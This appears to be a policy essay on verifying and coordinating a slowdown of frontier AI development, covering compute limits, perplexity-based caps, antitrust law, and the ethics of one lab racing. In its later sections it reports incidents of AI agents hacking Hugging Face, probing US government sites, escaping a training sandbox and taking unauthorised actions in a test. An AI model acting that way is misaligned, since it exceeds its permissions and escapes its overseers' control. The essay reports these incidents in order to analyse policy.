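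With offline licensing, for example, each licence would let a chip perform a set number of calculations. The chip would then slow down or stop until an authority issued a new licence, which could arrive on a physical device if the data centre had no internet connection. Intel already sells processors with features that customers can switch on later in a similar way.

The tools that could be ready soonest are also the easiest to get around:

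| Tool | What it would do | Development time, estimated in 2024 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Stop a chip when its budget runs out | Within a year, through a firmware update | Owners could tamper with chips or forge licences |
| Fixed sets | Limit how many chips can work together | Under a year | Labs can spread training across separate clusters |
| Tamper-proof caps | Count calculations and stop a chip at the limit | Several years | Labs can split a large run into small ones |
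| Model locking | Encrypt a trained model until an outside body approves its release | One to five years | The lab can still use the model internally |

Researchers at Google DeepMind have weakened the case for fixed sets by training models across clusters with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between them. Tamper-proof caps could handle runs split across clusters if every chip attached a "receipt" to its results showing how much computation went into them. Inspectors could then add up the receipts for a finished model. Nobody had built such a system at scale when Al Ramiah and colleagues wrote, but they describe it as an engineering problem that needs research and money.

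States have set up inspections of this kind before. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, and in the early 2000s its inspectors uncovered enrichment facilities that Iran had not declared. But North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and inspectors could not stop it from building weapons. Inspections therefore help more when states would hold back if they could trust each other than when a state is determined to race.

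### How cheaper training weakens the limits

Any fixed limit on computing power becomes weaker as researchers learn to do more with less. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If a model takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, an equally capable one will take

10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ

after t years. That falls below 10²² FLOP after a little over four years, and states would then no longer monitor the run at all. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would take only two years. A single discovery can also have a large effect. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about two years' worth of progress by itself.

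Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts could lower the limit whenever a model reached a given test score with less computation. But the cap on the size of unmonitored clusters would have to fall as well. If that cap started at 16 H100s and fell to a third of its size each year, it would be less than a single H100 after three years. Ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

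This is why their draft would also ban some AI research. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could check on them through interviews and whistleblowers. These checks would be much more intrusive than counting chips, and research ideas are easier to hide than data centres.

The structure for verifying a slowdown at large data centres is missing, but states could start building it with inspectors and chip registers while engineers work on better hardware. It would be expensive and might expose commercial and military secrets. Unless research slows too, verification could eventually become impossible in practice. A government that could start now but waits would then share the blame for its later inability, just as a man who boards a plane on the morning of his wedding is to blame for being unable to attend.

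### Perplexity as a shared speedometer

Computing power is only an indirect measure of what AI can do. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed a more direct one in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that labs should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If pᵢ is the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next, its average loss over N tokens is

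L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

and its perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options. Lower scores are better.

OpenAI calculates its own scores on a set of its internal source code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on this set, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He proposes that labs agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone might be a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

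OpenAI's leaders endorsed the idea eight days later but left out most of the terms an agreement would need. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it or what would happen if one did not. It is also unclear how labs would know when it was safe to continue. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), thinks nobody is likely to find strong evidence of that soon. If he is right, a temporary limit could last much longer than the labs expect.

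Comparing labs is difficult too, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one lab divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 150, their average losses are 1.0 and 0.8, so the second model wrongly looks better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic closer to any limit. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to correct, and they are right, since labs could divide the total loss by the number of characters instead. The labs would also need test material that does not belong to one of them. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could produce it fairly easily.

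### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

The score takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Kaplan's examples, as given in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) and by Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, are all OpenAI models:

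| Model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. OpenAI's perplexity figures show the same problem over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all the progress in between came from later stages of training.

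Kaplan's second objection is that labs could game the measure by changing how they train a model so that its loss gets worse while its abilities stay the same. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never uses the letter Z could still be very capable, but it would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but might miss subtler ones or be unsure whether an unusual training method counted as cheating.

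*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that even an honestly reported score can mislead, because perplexity does not always favour the more accurate of two models. Suppose one model gets nine out of ten yes-or-no questions right and is 60% confident each time, while another gets eight right and is 90% confident. Their average losses are 0.551 and 0.545, so the less accurate model has slightly better perplexity.

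Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models with unintended aims. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan's worry is the most serious of the three objections, because it means a limit could make AI more dangerous even if every lab kept to it.

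Larsen and colleagues add that labs would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. If a lab then broke the agreement, or a thief took its methods, progress could jump ahead. They still think a perplexity limit would do more good than harm, as long as a reasonable third party oversaw it, because even a temporary delay gains time and labs could add further limits later.

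### Combining several measures

Using limits on both computing power and perplexity would be safer than using either alone. Perplexity does not reflect the computation used for reinforcement learning, which the draft international agreement counts, but it does reflect more efficient pretraining, which a fixed limit on computing power does not account for.

The stage of training that matters most may also change over time. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws around pretraining just as it seemed to be reaching its limits. According to OpenAI's figures, pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

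Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Another approach is to limit the computing power that labs spend on making AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest a definition of that work meant to hold up even when companies relabel their projects. They would count doubtful cases towards the limit, since missing work that speeds up AI is worse than including work that does not.

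Someone would have to check all these figures, and labs are reluctant to reveal them. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. An auditor could avoid disclosing such evidence by reporting only whether a lab was within the limit, but rivals would then have to trust the auditor.

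Labs could agree to slow down based on several rough measures of AI, even though none will capture everything that matters, and revise them as problems appeared. They lack a common test set, an auditor they all accept and a decision about where the first limit should be, but they could start work on all three now.

### Permission for rivals to agree

Even if labs could agree on a limit and check that everyone kept to it, signing the agreement might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on deals between competitors, forbids unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps. European Union law specifically mentions agreements that limit "technical development".

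Governments have acted against companies that agreed with competitors to hold back a technology. In 1969 the US government sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the case was settled the same year. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

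Those companies held back technology that protects people, whereas labs would be holding back technology that may endanger them. This difference is morally important, but American courts may give it little weight. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and only a statute could make an exception. A lab would be making a similar argument if it defended a slowdown by saying that competition made AI dangerous.

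However, Altman has said that labs need not wait for an antitrust exemption to address safety, and he is right about many steps. The Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade applies to agreements, so any lab can slow its own work or publish its test results. Rivals may also lobby the government together for a law that limits them all. Joint safety research carries less legal risk because a 1984 law, since extended, requires courts to weigh the research's benefits. Companies that register a project under that law can also avoid triple damages. The law would probably not protect an agreement to restrict each company's separate research.

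A common limit on training would do most to slow the race, but it also carries the greatest legal risk. Conditional commitments are risky too, because a court could treat matching promises as an agreement. It would be safer for each lab to adopt the same published limit independently, which is roughly how Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal. But a court could still infer an agreement if the labs had discussed the limit beforehand.

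Official encouragement is not enough to protect them. Altman has linked the perplexity proposal to a White House accord in which labs agreed to set safety standards. But in 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not escape the Sherman Act just because officials knew of their scheme and tacitly approved. The labs would need formal protection, and American law offers several ways to provide it:

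- The Justice Department can issue a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a proposed agreement. This is the simplest option, but it does not stop states or private companies from suing.
- Under the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors that serve national defence, and participants gain a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.
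- Congress can pass an exemption, as the labs have asked, or impose the limit itself, in which case they would not need to agree on anything.

A narrow antitrust exemption would reduce the risk, raised by critics such as Hanley and Rao, of sheltering the leading labs from competition. It could cover safety tests and limits on training, but not prices, customers or release dates. It could also require an official to attend every meeting, and expire unless Congress renewed it. The exemption would not bind the European Union, where the labs also do business, so they would need to satisfy its competition authorities as well.

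Antitrust law is an obstacle that governments can remove. Until they do, it may excuse a lab for not signing a common limit, but not for failing to draft one and ask the Justice Department whether it would object.

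## What a lab may do while the others keep racing

A lab that wants a slowdown but has not secured one must decide what to do with its own models. The usual defence of continuing is that if this lab stops, someone less careful will build the same thing. Anthropic warned in its February 2026 safety policy that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026) quotes Jared Kaplan as telling TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

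This defence mixes two claims. The first, which philosophers call the no-difference argument, is that stopping would change nothing because others would build the same systems anyway. The second is that stopping would make things worse because the others are more dangerous. They cannot both be true, since a lab whose departure would change nothing is not preventing anything worse. The first claim could at most show that racing is permissible, while the second might even show that a lab has a duty to race.

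### If someone else would build it anyway

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the no-difference argument in a 1975 paper (Glover, 2003, in Polish translation). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but points out, correctly, that someone else would otherwise take the job. Glover observes that a hired killer could make the same argument.

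Even so, he does not think an act is wrong if it truly makes no difference. He judges acts by their consequences, and he replies that people often overlook some of them.

They overlook small harms, for example. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. In the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's plate. Before the second, some of them feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit leaves believing he has done no harm, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for a fraction of it, even if that fraction is too small to notice.

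He contrasts this with harms that have a sharp threshold. If a candidate is going to win by a thousand votes, one more vote doesn't change the result. A lab is like a bandit if each lab's work takes a little time away from safety research. It is like the extra voter only if the other labs will cross a fatal threshold at the same time whatever it does, which is much harder to believe. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint removed about a quarter as much risk as full coordination would have.

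People also overlook their influence on others. A scientist who refuses weapons work on principle makes the work a little less respectable, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover admits that an unknown scientist with a large family and no other job might still be justified in accepting it. But a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell would have mattered a great deal, and a leading lab's influence is much closer to Russell's than to the unknown scientist's.

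Sometimes this influence feeds on itself, which Glover calls a spiral. When people sell a falling currency, others lose confidence in it and sell too. A lab could start a spiral of restraint by stopping, or a spiral of racing by speeding up. Nobody can say in advance how many labs would have to stop before the rest followed.

The leading labs' own accounts of their influence also count against the no-difference argument. Amodei says that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If so, a leading lab that stopped would presumably slow the field at least a little.

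### Harms with more causes than they need

Racing could still be wrong even if one lab's decision would change nothing. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes two people who shoot someone at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed the victim, so neither person makes a difference. If only the effects of each separate act mattered, neither would have done anything wrong, which is absurd. A harm like this, with more causes than it needs, is called overdetermined.

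Parfit's solution is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. To avoid blaming bystanders, he counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. The victim would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire is not to blame, because X and Y could have prevented the death without him.

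If five labs are racing and any one of them could cause a catastrophe alone, the smallest group that could prevent it is all five. None of them can excuse itself by pointing to the other four. The rule is less clear if it takes at least two racing labs to cause the catastrophe. Any four labs could then prevent it by stopping, so there are five equally small groups. Parfit accepts that his rule needs an addition for such cases. It would be strange if the labs escaped blame because they could have prevented the catastrophe in more than one way.

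Critics have questioned what makes such acts wrong. Petersson, in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, argues that each gunman's act is wrong because of how it is causally connected to the death, not merely because it belongs to a set. This would make little difference to a frontier lab, which is causally involved in whatever its models do. *Overdetermination and Obligation* argues that right and wrong in these cases depend on the intentions of those who act. On that view, a lab that races for profit could be acting wrongly while one that does the same work to reduce the danger is not.

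A simpler reply is that labs are never certain that their choices make no difference. Shrader-Frechette (1987) argues that assessing probabilities accounts for tiny effects on large numbers of people better than Parfit's approach does. Parfit himself insists that when the stakes are very high, people should not ignore even a very small chance. A nuclear engineer might reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but not the same chance of killing a million. A lab that reduced the probability of human extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, counting only the eight billion people now alive.

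### If a rival would be more dangerous

The claim that stopping would make things worse is a lesser-evil argument. Anthropic relies on it in *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values it wants its models to have. The company calls its work "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier.

One of Parfit's cases supports this kind of reasoning. X has tricked someone into drinking poison, and the victim will die painfully within minutes. Y can save another person's life, but only by doing something that will kill the victim at once, without pain. Parfit thinks Y ought to do it, because the victim is no worse off and somebody else lives.

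Glover discusses a similar example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A traveller in South America finds soldiers about to shoot 20 captives. If he shoots one of them himself, the soldiers will free the rest. Williams thinks it isn't obvious that the traveller should accept. Glover thinks that if the traveller refuses in order to avoid killing anyone himself, he gives too much weight to his own character when other people will die as a result.

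Y and the traveller had no part in creating the danger, whereas a racing lab's own work is one of the reasons its rivals race. Their acts also replace a worse outcome. The soldiers stop once the traveller shoots one captive, but a careful lab's rivals can go on building dangerous systems after it builds its own. Glover's chemist at least fills a post that someone else would have taken, whereas a lab that joins the AI race need not displace another.

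To see what the lesser-evil argument needs, suppose that only the first lab to build superintelligence can cause a catastrophe. This is generous to the argument, since later systems could be dangerous too. Let q be the chance that the careful lab gets there first if it races, and s the risk of catastrophe if it does. Let r be the risk from its rivals if it stops, and r′ the risk if one of them wins while it is still racing. Carrying on reduces the total risk if

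qs + (1 − q)r′ < r.

If the careful lab has a one-in-three chance of winning, its own risk is 10%, and its rivals' risk without it is 20%, the result depends on how its presence affects them:

| Rivals' risk while the careful lab races | Total risk if it races | Total risk if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 13.3% | 20% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 20% |
| 25% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 20% |

These figures are invented, but they show that being twice as safe as its rivals is not enough to justify a lab's decision to race. If its presence leaves everyone less time for safety work, and this raises the rivals' risk from 20% to more than 25%, the world would be better off without the lab in the race.

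Amodei thinks Anthropic has the opposite effect. He asks candidates who join because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He believes Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall. But he also says a company that is not in the lead still has this influence, though less of it. A lab could therefore keep some of its influence while staying just behind the frontier, where it would put less pressure on the others. This makes the lesser-evil argument a better defence of staying in business than of trying to be first.

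### Who judges, and what happens when everyone does

The lab has to estimate all four quantities, and it has a large financial interest in the answer. Anthropic has recognised a similar problem. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic said it revised its policy partly because the old version discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, which would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. A lab has the same incentive not to find that its presence makes the race more dangerous if that finding would require it to stop.

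Each lab also knows its own precautions and good intentions better than its rivals'. All five labs could each sincerely believe they were the most careful, and at least four would be wrong. An outside body with access to several labs could compare them much more reliably. It should probably also ask what people outside the industry think, since they would bear most of the risk.

Even if each lab judged its rivals correctly, the argument that powerful AI is "coming regardless" would tend to make itself true. Suppose that each of the five labs would prefer all of them to stop but keeps going because the other four are. Each is right that the others will continue, but they will continue because they are all reasoning the same way. So although no single lab can keep powerful AI from coming, whether it comes depends on what all five do.

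Parfit thinks that someone who makes the best choice, given what others are doing, may still have failed to do what they ought. They should also have asked whether they belonged to a group that could have done better, and whether they could have persuaded the others in it to do so. A lab may treat its rivals' decisions as fixed only to the extent that it cannot influence them. The lesser-evil argument cannot replace the duty to organise, because a lab that has not tried to change its rivals' minds does not yet know that racing is the lesser evil.

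### Doubting the others and standing ready

In *Distributing Collective Obligation*, Sean Aas explains more exactly when a member of a group may leave its part undone. In his first example, a company has a duty to tow a car. The driver's part is to hitch up the car and take it to the company's lot, but this is pointless if the owner has not provided a lot. So a member does not always have to do its part. But if members had to act only when the others did, a company whose staff all hated their jobs would have no duties. The staff could "let each other off the hook", a phrase Aas takes from the philosopher Robert Goodin.

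Lawford-Smith's rule excuses members who reasonably believe that too few others will act. Aas tests it with the case of the Roman emperor Caligula's bodyguards. Only the guards can stop his atrocities, and only by killing him together. They cannot plan in secret, and a guard who strikes alone will suffer horribly. Each guard thinks the others are decent and might join in, but cannot be sure.

None of the guards can reasonably believe that the others would refuse, so Lawford-Smith's rule would require each to strike first. Aas thinks this is too demanding, and that a guard who reasonably doubts that the others will help should be excused from striking first.

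Then he changes the story. Some guards would lose their nerve even if the others had already begun. They have the same doubts as the rest, but Aas thinks they have broken their duty, while guards who really are ready to act have not. A member must therefore do one of two things:

1. do its part, or
2. reasonably doubt that enough others will do theirs, and be ready to do its part if it becomes sure enough that they will.

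How sure a member must be before acting depends on what would happen if it acted alone. A guard who faces torture may wait for strong evidence. A lab that would lose some revenue and a few months of its lead should act on weaker evidence, and the more dangerous the race, the weaker that evidence can be.

The kind of readiness also matters. If lab A will stop only after lab B has stopped, and B only after A has, neither will ever stop, even though both are willing. Following Goodin, Aas suggests that each member may also have to be willing to respond to the other's willingness. A and B could, for example, agree to stop at noon on the same day.

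A member cannot simply keep its readiness private either. Aas discusses Lawford-Smith's example of the German officers who might have overthrown Hitler. Suppose they could not find one another because an old code of honour forbade the lies needed to deceive the secret police. Aas thinks that if they could have given up this code, being ready to act would have included doing so, unless it was too dangerous or lying was wrong even for this purpose. When people can do their part only after removing an obstacle to cooperation, they must be willing to help remove it.

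Aas's condition covers a member's share of a joint duty, which for a lab is the duty to help slow AI. It does not weaken the lab's separate duty not to endanger people. A guard who waits only fails to stop someone else's crimes, but a lab that waits may be training the next dangerous model.

### What readiness means for a lab

A lab could claim to be ready to stop without having changed anything it does. Aas warns that conditional intentions should not be "too cheap". A lab's readiness would also be worth little if its rivals could not recognise it.

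The lab would need to say publicly which rivals have to stop for it to stop too, what counts as stopping and what evidence it would accept. "We will stop when the industry does" is too vague to trigger a stop. A condition that includes every developer in the world, even those years behind, is precise but will probably never be met. A better one might be that the lab will start no larger training run once three named rivals have agreed to the same limit and let in inspectors. The lab should also say that it is willing to begin on the same day as they do.

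A lab has to state the conditions on its promise to slow down openly from the start. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is a post by Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision of Anthropic's policy. One reader commented that it would be strange if an earlier kind of promise to delay AI development "if needed" had silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". A rival needs to know about such exceptions before it relies on the promise and stops its own work.

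Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a different sort of trigger because it depends on the company's own beliefs, and he does not say what evidence would change them. It also gives rivals no reason to slow down, because nothing they do would set it off.

The lab would need a plan for stopping that specifies which training runs would end, who could give the order and whether investors could overrule it. The plan should also cover how the lab would pay for the computing power it has already ordered. The lab could prepare by negotiating contracts that let it delay purchases, and by planning to move researchers and chips to safety work. It could also rehearse by halting one large run for a week to see what goes wrong.

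A lab that is ready to stop should not make it harder for others to stop. It should not oppose the inspections an agreement would need, or speed up in secret while it negotiates. Breaking promises does similar damage. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the company's withdrawal of earlier commitments as a matter of trust. A lab can have good reasons for withdrawing a promise, but its rivals will trust its next one less.

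### Three policies for one lab

A lab whose rivals are racing could stop alone, race without conditions, or continue while making a credible offer to stop if enough of them do. Racing without conditions is the hardest to defend, because the offer might end the race while giving up almost none of the lab's lead. Even a lab that is right that racing is less bad than stopping alone has reason to make the offer, because a slowdown by everyone would usually be safer than a race that the most careful lab might lose. An exception would be a slowdown that let a still more dangerous developer overtake the labs that agreed to it, but the lab could set the conditions of its offer to rule that out.

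The choice between stopping and offering to stop is closer. In the worst row of the table of risks above, the total risk is 23.3% if the careful lab races and 20% if it stops. Suppose that a slowdown by all the labs would lower the risk to 5%, and let p be the chance that the offer brings one about. Continuing with an offer is safer than stopping alone if

5p + 23.3(1 − p) < 20,

which is true when p is above about 18%. But stopping might also persuade others. If it had a 10% chance of leading to the same general slowdown, the risk after stopping would be 18.5%, and the offer would need at least a 26% chance of success.

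Whether a lab would persuade rivals better by stopping first or by offering to stop if they do depends on the rivals' incentives. Stopping first may work in an assurance game, where each lab prefers to stop if the others do. But in a prisoner's dilemma, where each lab gains by continuing whatever the others do, the lab would give up the only thing it had to bargain with. A conditional offer keeps that bargaining power, but only if rivals can see that the lab would honour it. A lab with a history of dropping commitments might have to stop some of its work first to be believed.

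The moral views differ on what the lab should do until its rivals answer:

| What matters morally | Policy for the lab | Facts that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| The consequences of the lab's own choice (Glover) | Whichever leaves the lowest total risk | How its work affects rivals, and whether stopping would start a spiral |
| What the labs do together (Parfit) | Stop, unless continuing prevents a greater harm; try to persuade the others either way | Whether it is adding to the danger or only responding to it |
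| The lab's intentions (*Overdetermination and Obligation*) | Continue only if it is really trying to reduce the danger | What it would do if its rivals stopped |
| Not endangering people | Stop building anything too dangerous, whatever others do | How dangerous its own next system is |
| Its share of a joint duty (Aas) | Continue with a credible offer | Whether its doubts are reasonable and it is ready to stop |

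A credible offer is useful on all of these views, even where it isn't enough. It helps persuade rivals, and it is some of the best evidence of a lab's intentions, because a lab racing only to win would not want its rivals to accept.

The deepest disagreement is over whether a lab may build a system it thinks too dangerous to build when it believes its rivals would build something worse. Someone who cares only about total risk could tell the lab to go ahead, but someone who puts the duty not to endanger people first would tell it to stop, because the people at risk have not agreed to let this lab gamble with their lives to save them from another. Glover would call stopping a way of keeping one's hands clean while others come to harm. His criticism has force when the lab can be confident that going ahead would save lives, as the traveller in Williams's example can. A lab that has to guess how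 its rivals will respond, and would profit from going ahead, can rarely be that confident.

A lab can also avoid much of the conflict by stopping only part of its work. It could refuse to train the systems it considers too dangerous, keep selling and studying its existing models, and offer to accept wider limits if its rivals do. It would fall behind them, but it would keep its income and much of its ability to do safety research, two of the main things labs say they would lose by stopping.

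## What the labs have done, measured against the duty

In 2026 each leading lab could have made its rivals a definite offer and stopped its own most dangerous work while it waited for an answer. The labs stopped some of that work but did very little to make such offers.

The labs have taken four kinds of steps: talk, which commits nobody to anything; conditional commitments, which take effect when enough others match them; unilateral acts, which change a lab's own conduct whatever its rivals do; and shared structures, which are rules or bodies that several labs accept.

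| Date in 2026 | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its general promise to pause alone | Withdrawal of a unilateral commitment |
| June | Anthropic calls for a coordinated way to pause | Talk, with a promise to bring others together |
| July and August | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training | Unilateral acts |
| September | OpenAI pauses training again and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Unilateral acts |
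| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | A weak shared structure, not about pace |
| October | Outside evaluators start work inside Anthropic | Unilateral act |
| November | Amodei proposes a law, and Anthropic starts to follow parts of it | Talk and unilateral acts |
| 30 November | OpenAI proposes common limits | Talk that invites a commitment |

None of these is a conditional commitment that names the partners, the limit and the date.

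### Anthropic's changing promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its models became too capable for its existing safeguards. The promise did not depend on what rivals did, except in an extreme emergency. A version from October 2024 widened the exception. If a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without comparable safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because it would then add little to the total risk. This is close to the no-difference argument, but Anthropic also promised that in that case it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

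The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped the general promise to pause unilaterally. TIME reported that Anthropic would now delay its work if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Tying a delay to having a lead makes sense, because one lab's delay can slow the frontier only if that lab is ahead. By September Karpf thought Anthropic was winning the race, so the company may well have met the first half of the condition. The second half depends on Anthropic's own opinion, as does Amodei's later promise to stop if safe AI proved impossible, so outsiders can hardly tell when the company has broken its commitment.

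Four months later, on 4 June, Anthropic called for a verifiable way to slow or temporarily pause frontier development if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026). Anthropic said Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May. In its view, a meaningful pause would need agreement among several well-resourced labs, and rules about what starts a pause, what ends it and who oversees it. A single company could pause more easily, but would mainly hand the lead to somebody else.

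This was a good list of what was missing, but it included no draft of any item. The most useful part was a plan to bring policymakers, researchers and other AI companies together in the following months. Other labs can accept an invitation, so the plan counts towards the duty to organise, though only as a first step.

### The pauses of the summer and autumn

Within weeks of that call, each of the two leading labs paused on its own. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

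Anthropic disclosed its own pause around the start of September. It had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. Yet Anthropic had said in mid-August that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were in place (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

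OpenAI paused again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and reports that it expected to have to pause again. Constantin reports that OpenAI gave a somewhat different reason for the September pause in November: an agent had escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it.

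Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that OpenAI had also dropped its planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

These decisions are strong evidence that a lab can slow down despite competition. Early in the year, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, and two weeks is about an eighth of that. The leaders could therefore pause for that long without losing their lead over open-weight developers, although a close rival could still gain on them.

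The cost of the pauses is less clear. OpenAI wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in November of "a real competitive cost", but gave no total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI, with annual revenue of about $70 billion, takes in that much in half an hour to two hours, so the lost time must have hurt it more.

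The new safeguards slow the work too. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. If a lab has a fixed amount of computing power for such work, it can then do only

1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.83,

or 83%, as much of it. A common monitoring standard could therefore slow every lab a little, even without a limit on training.

The pauses did more to meet the duty not to endanger people than the duty to organise. Both companies rightly stopped after their own systems had misbehaved, but neither asked its rivals for anything in return. The first two pauses became public only when they were mostly or entirely over, so other labs had little chance to pause in response. OpenAI's September announcement was more useful because it came as the pause began.

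Still, two rivals stopped some training after the same summer's accidents, without an agreement between them. Roon, a commentator on AI whom Nolan quotes, suggested that the employees' July statement deserved some credit, but hoped that next time labs would act before losing control of their systems. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but thought serious preventative controls were still missing. He asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

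*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman talked to staff in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. Two weeks later, OpenAI paused alone.

### From speeches to proposals

OpenAI's public position became more definite during the autumn. In its October policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company supported pacing through collective action by labs, together with government measures to change incentives and help with monitoring, and promised concrete proposals "soon". The perplexity proposal came in November, followed by OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

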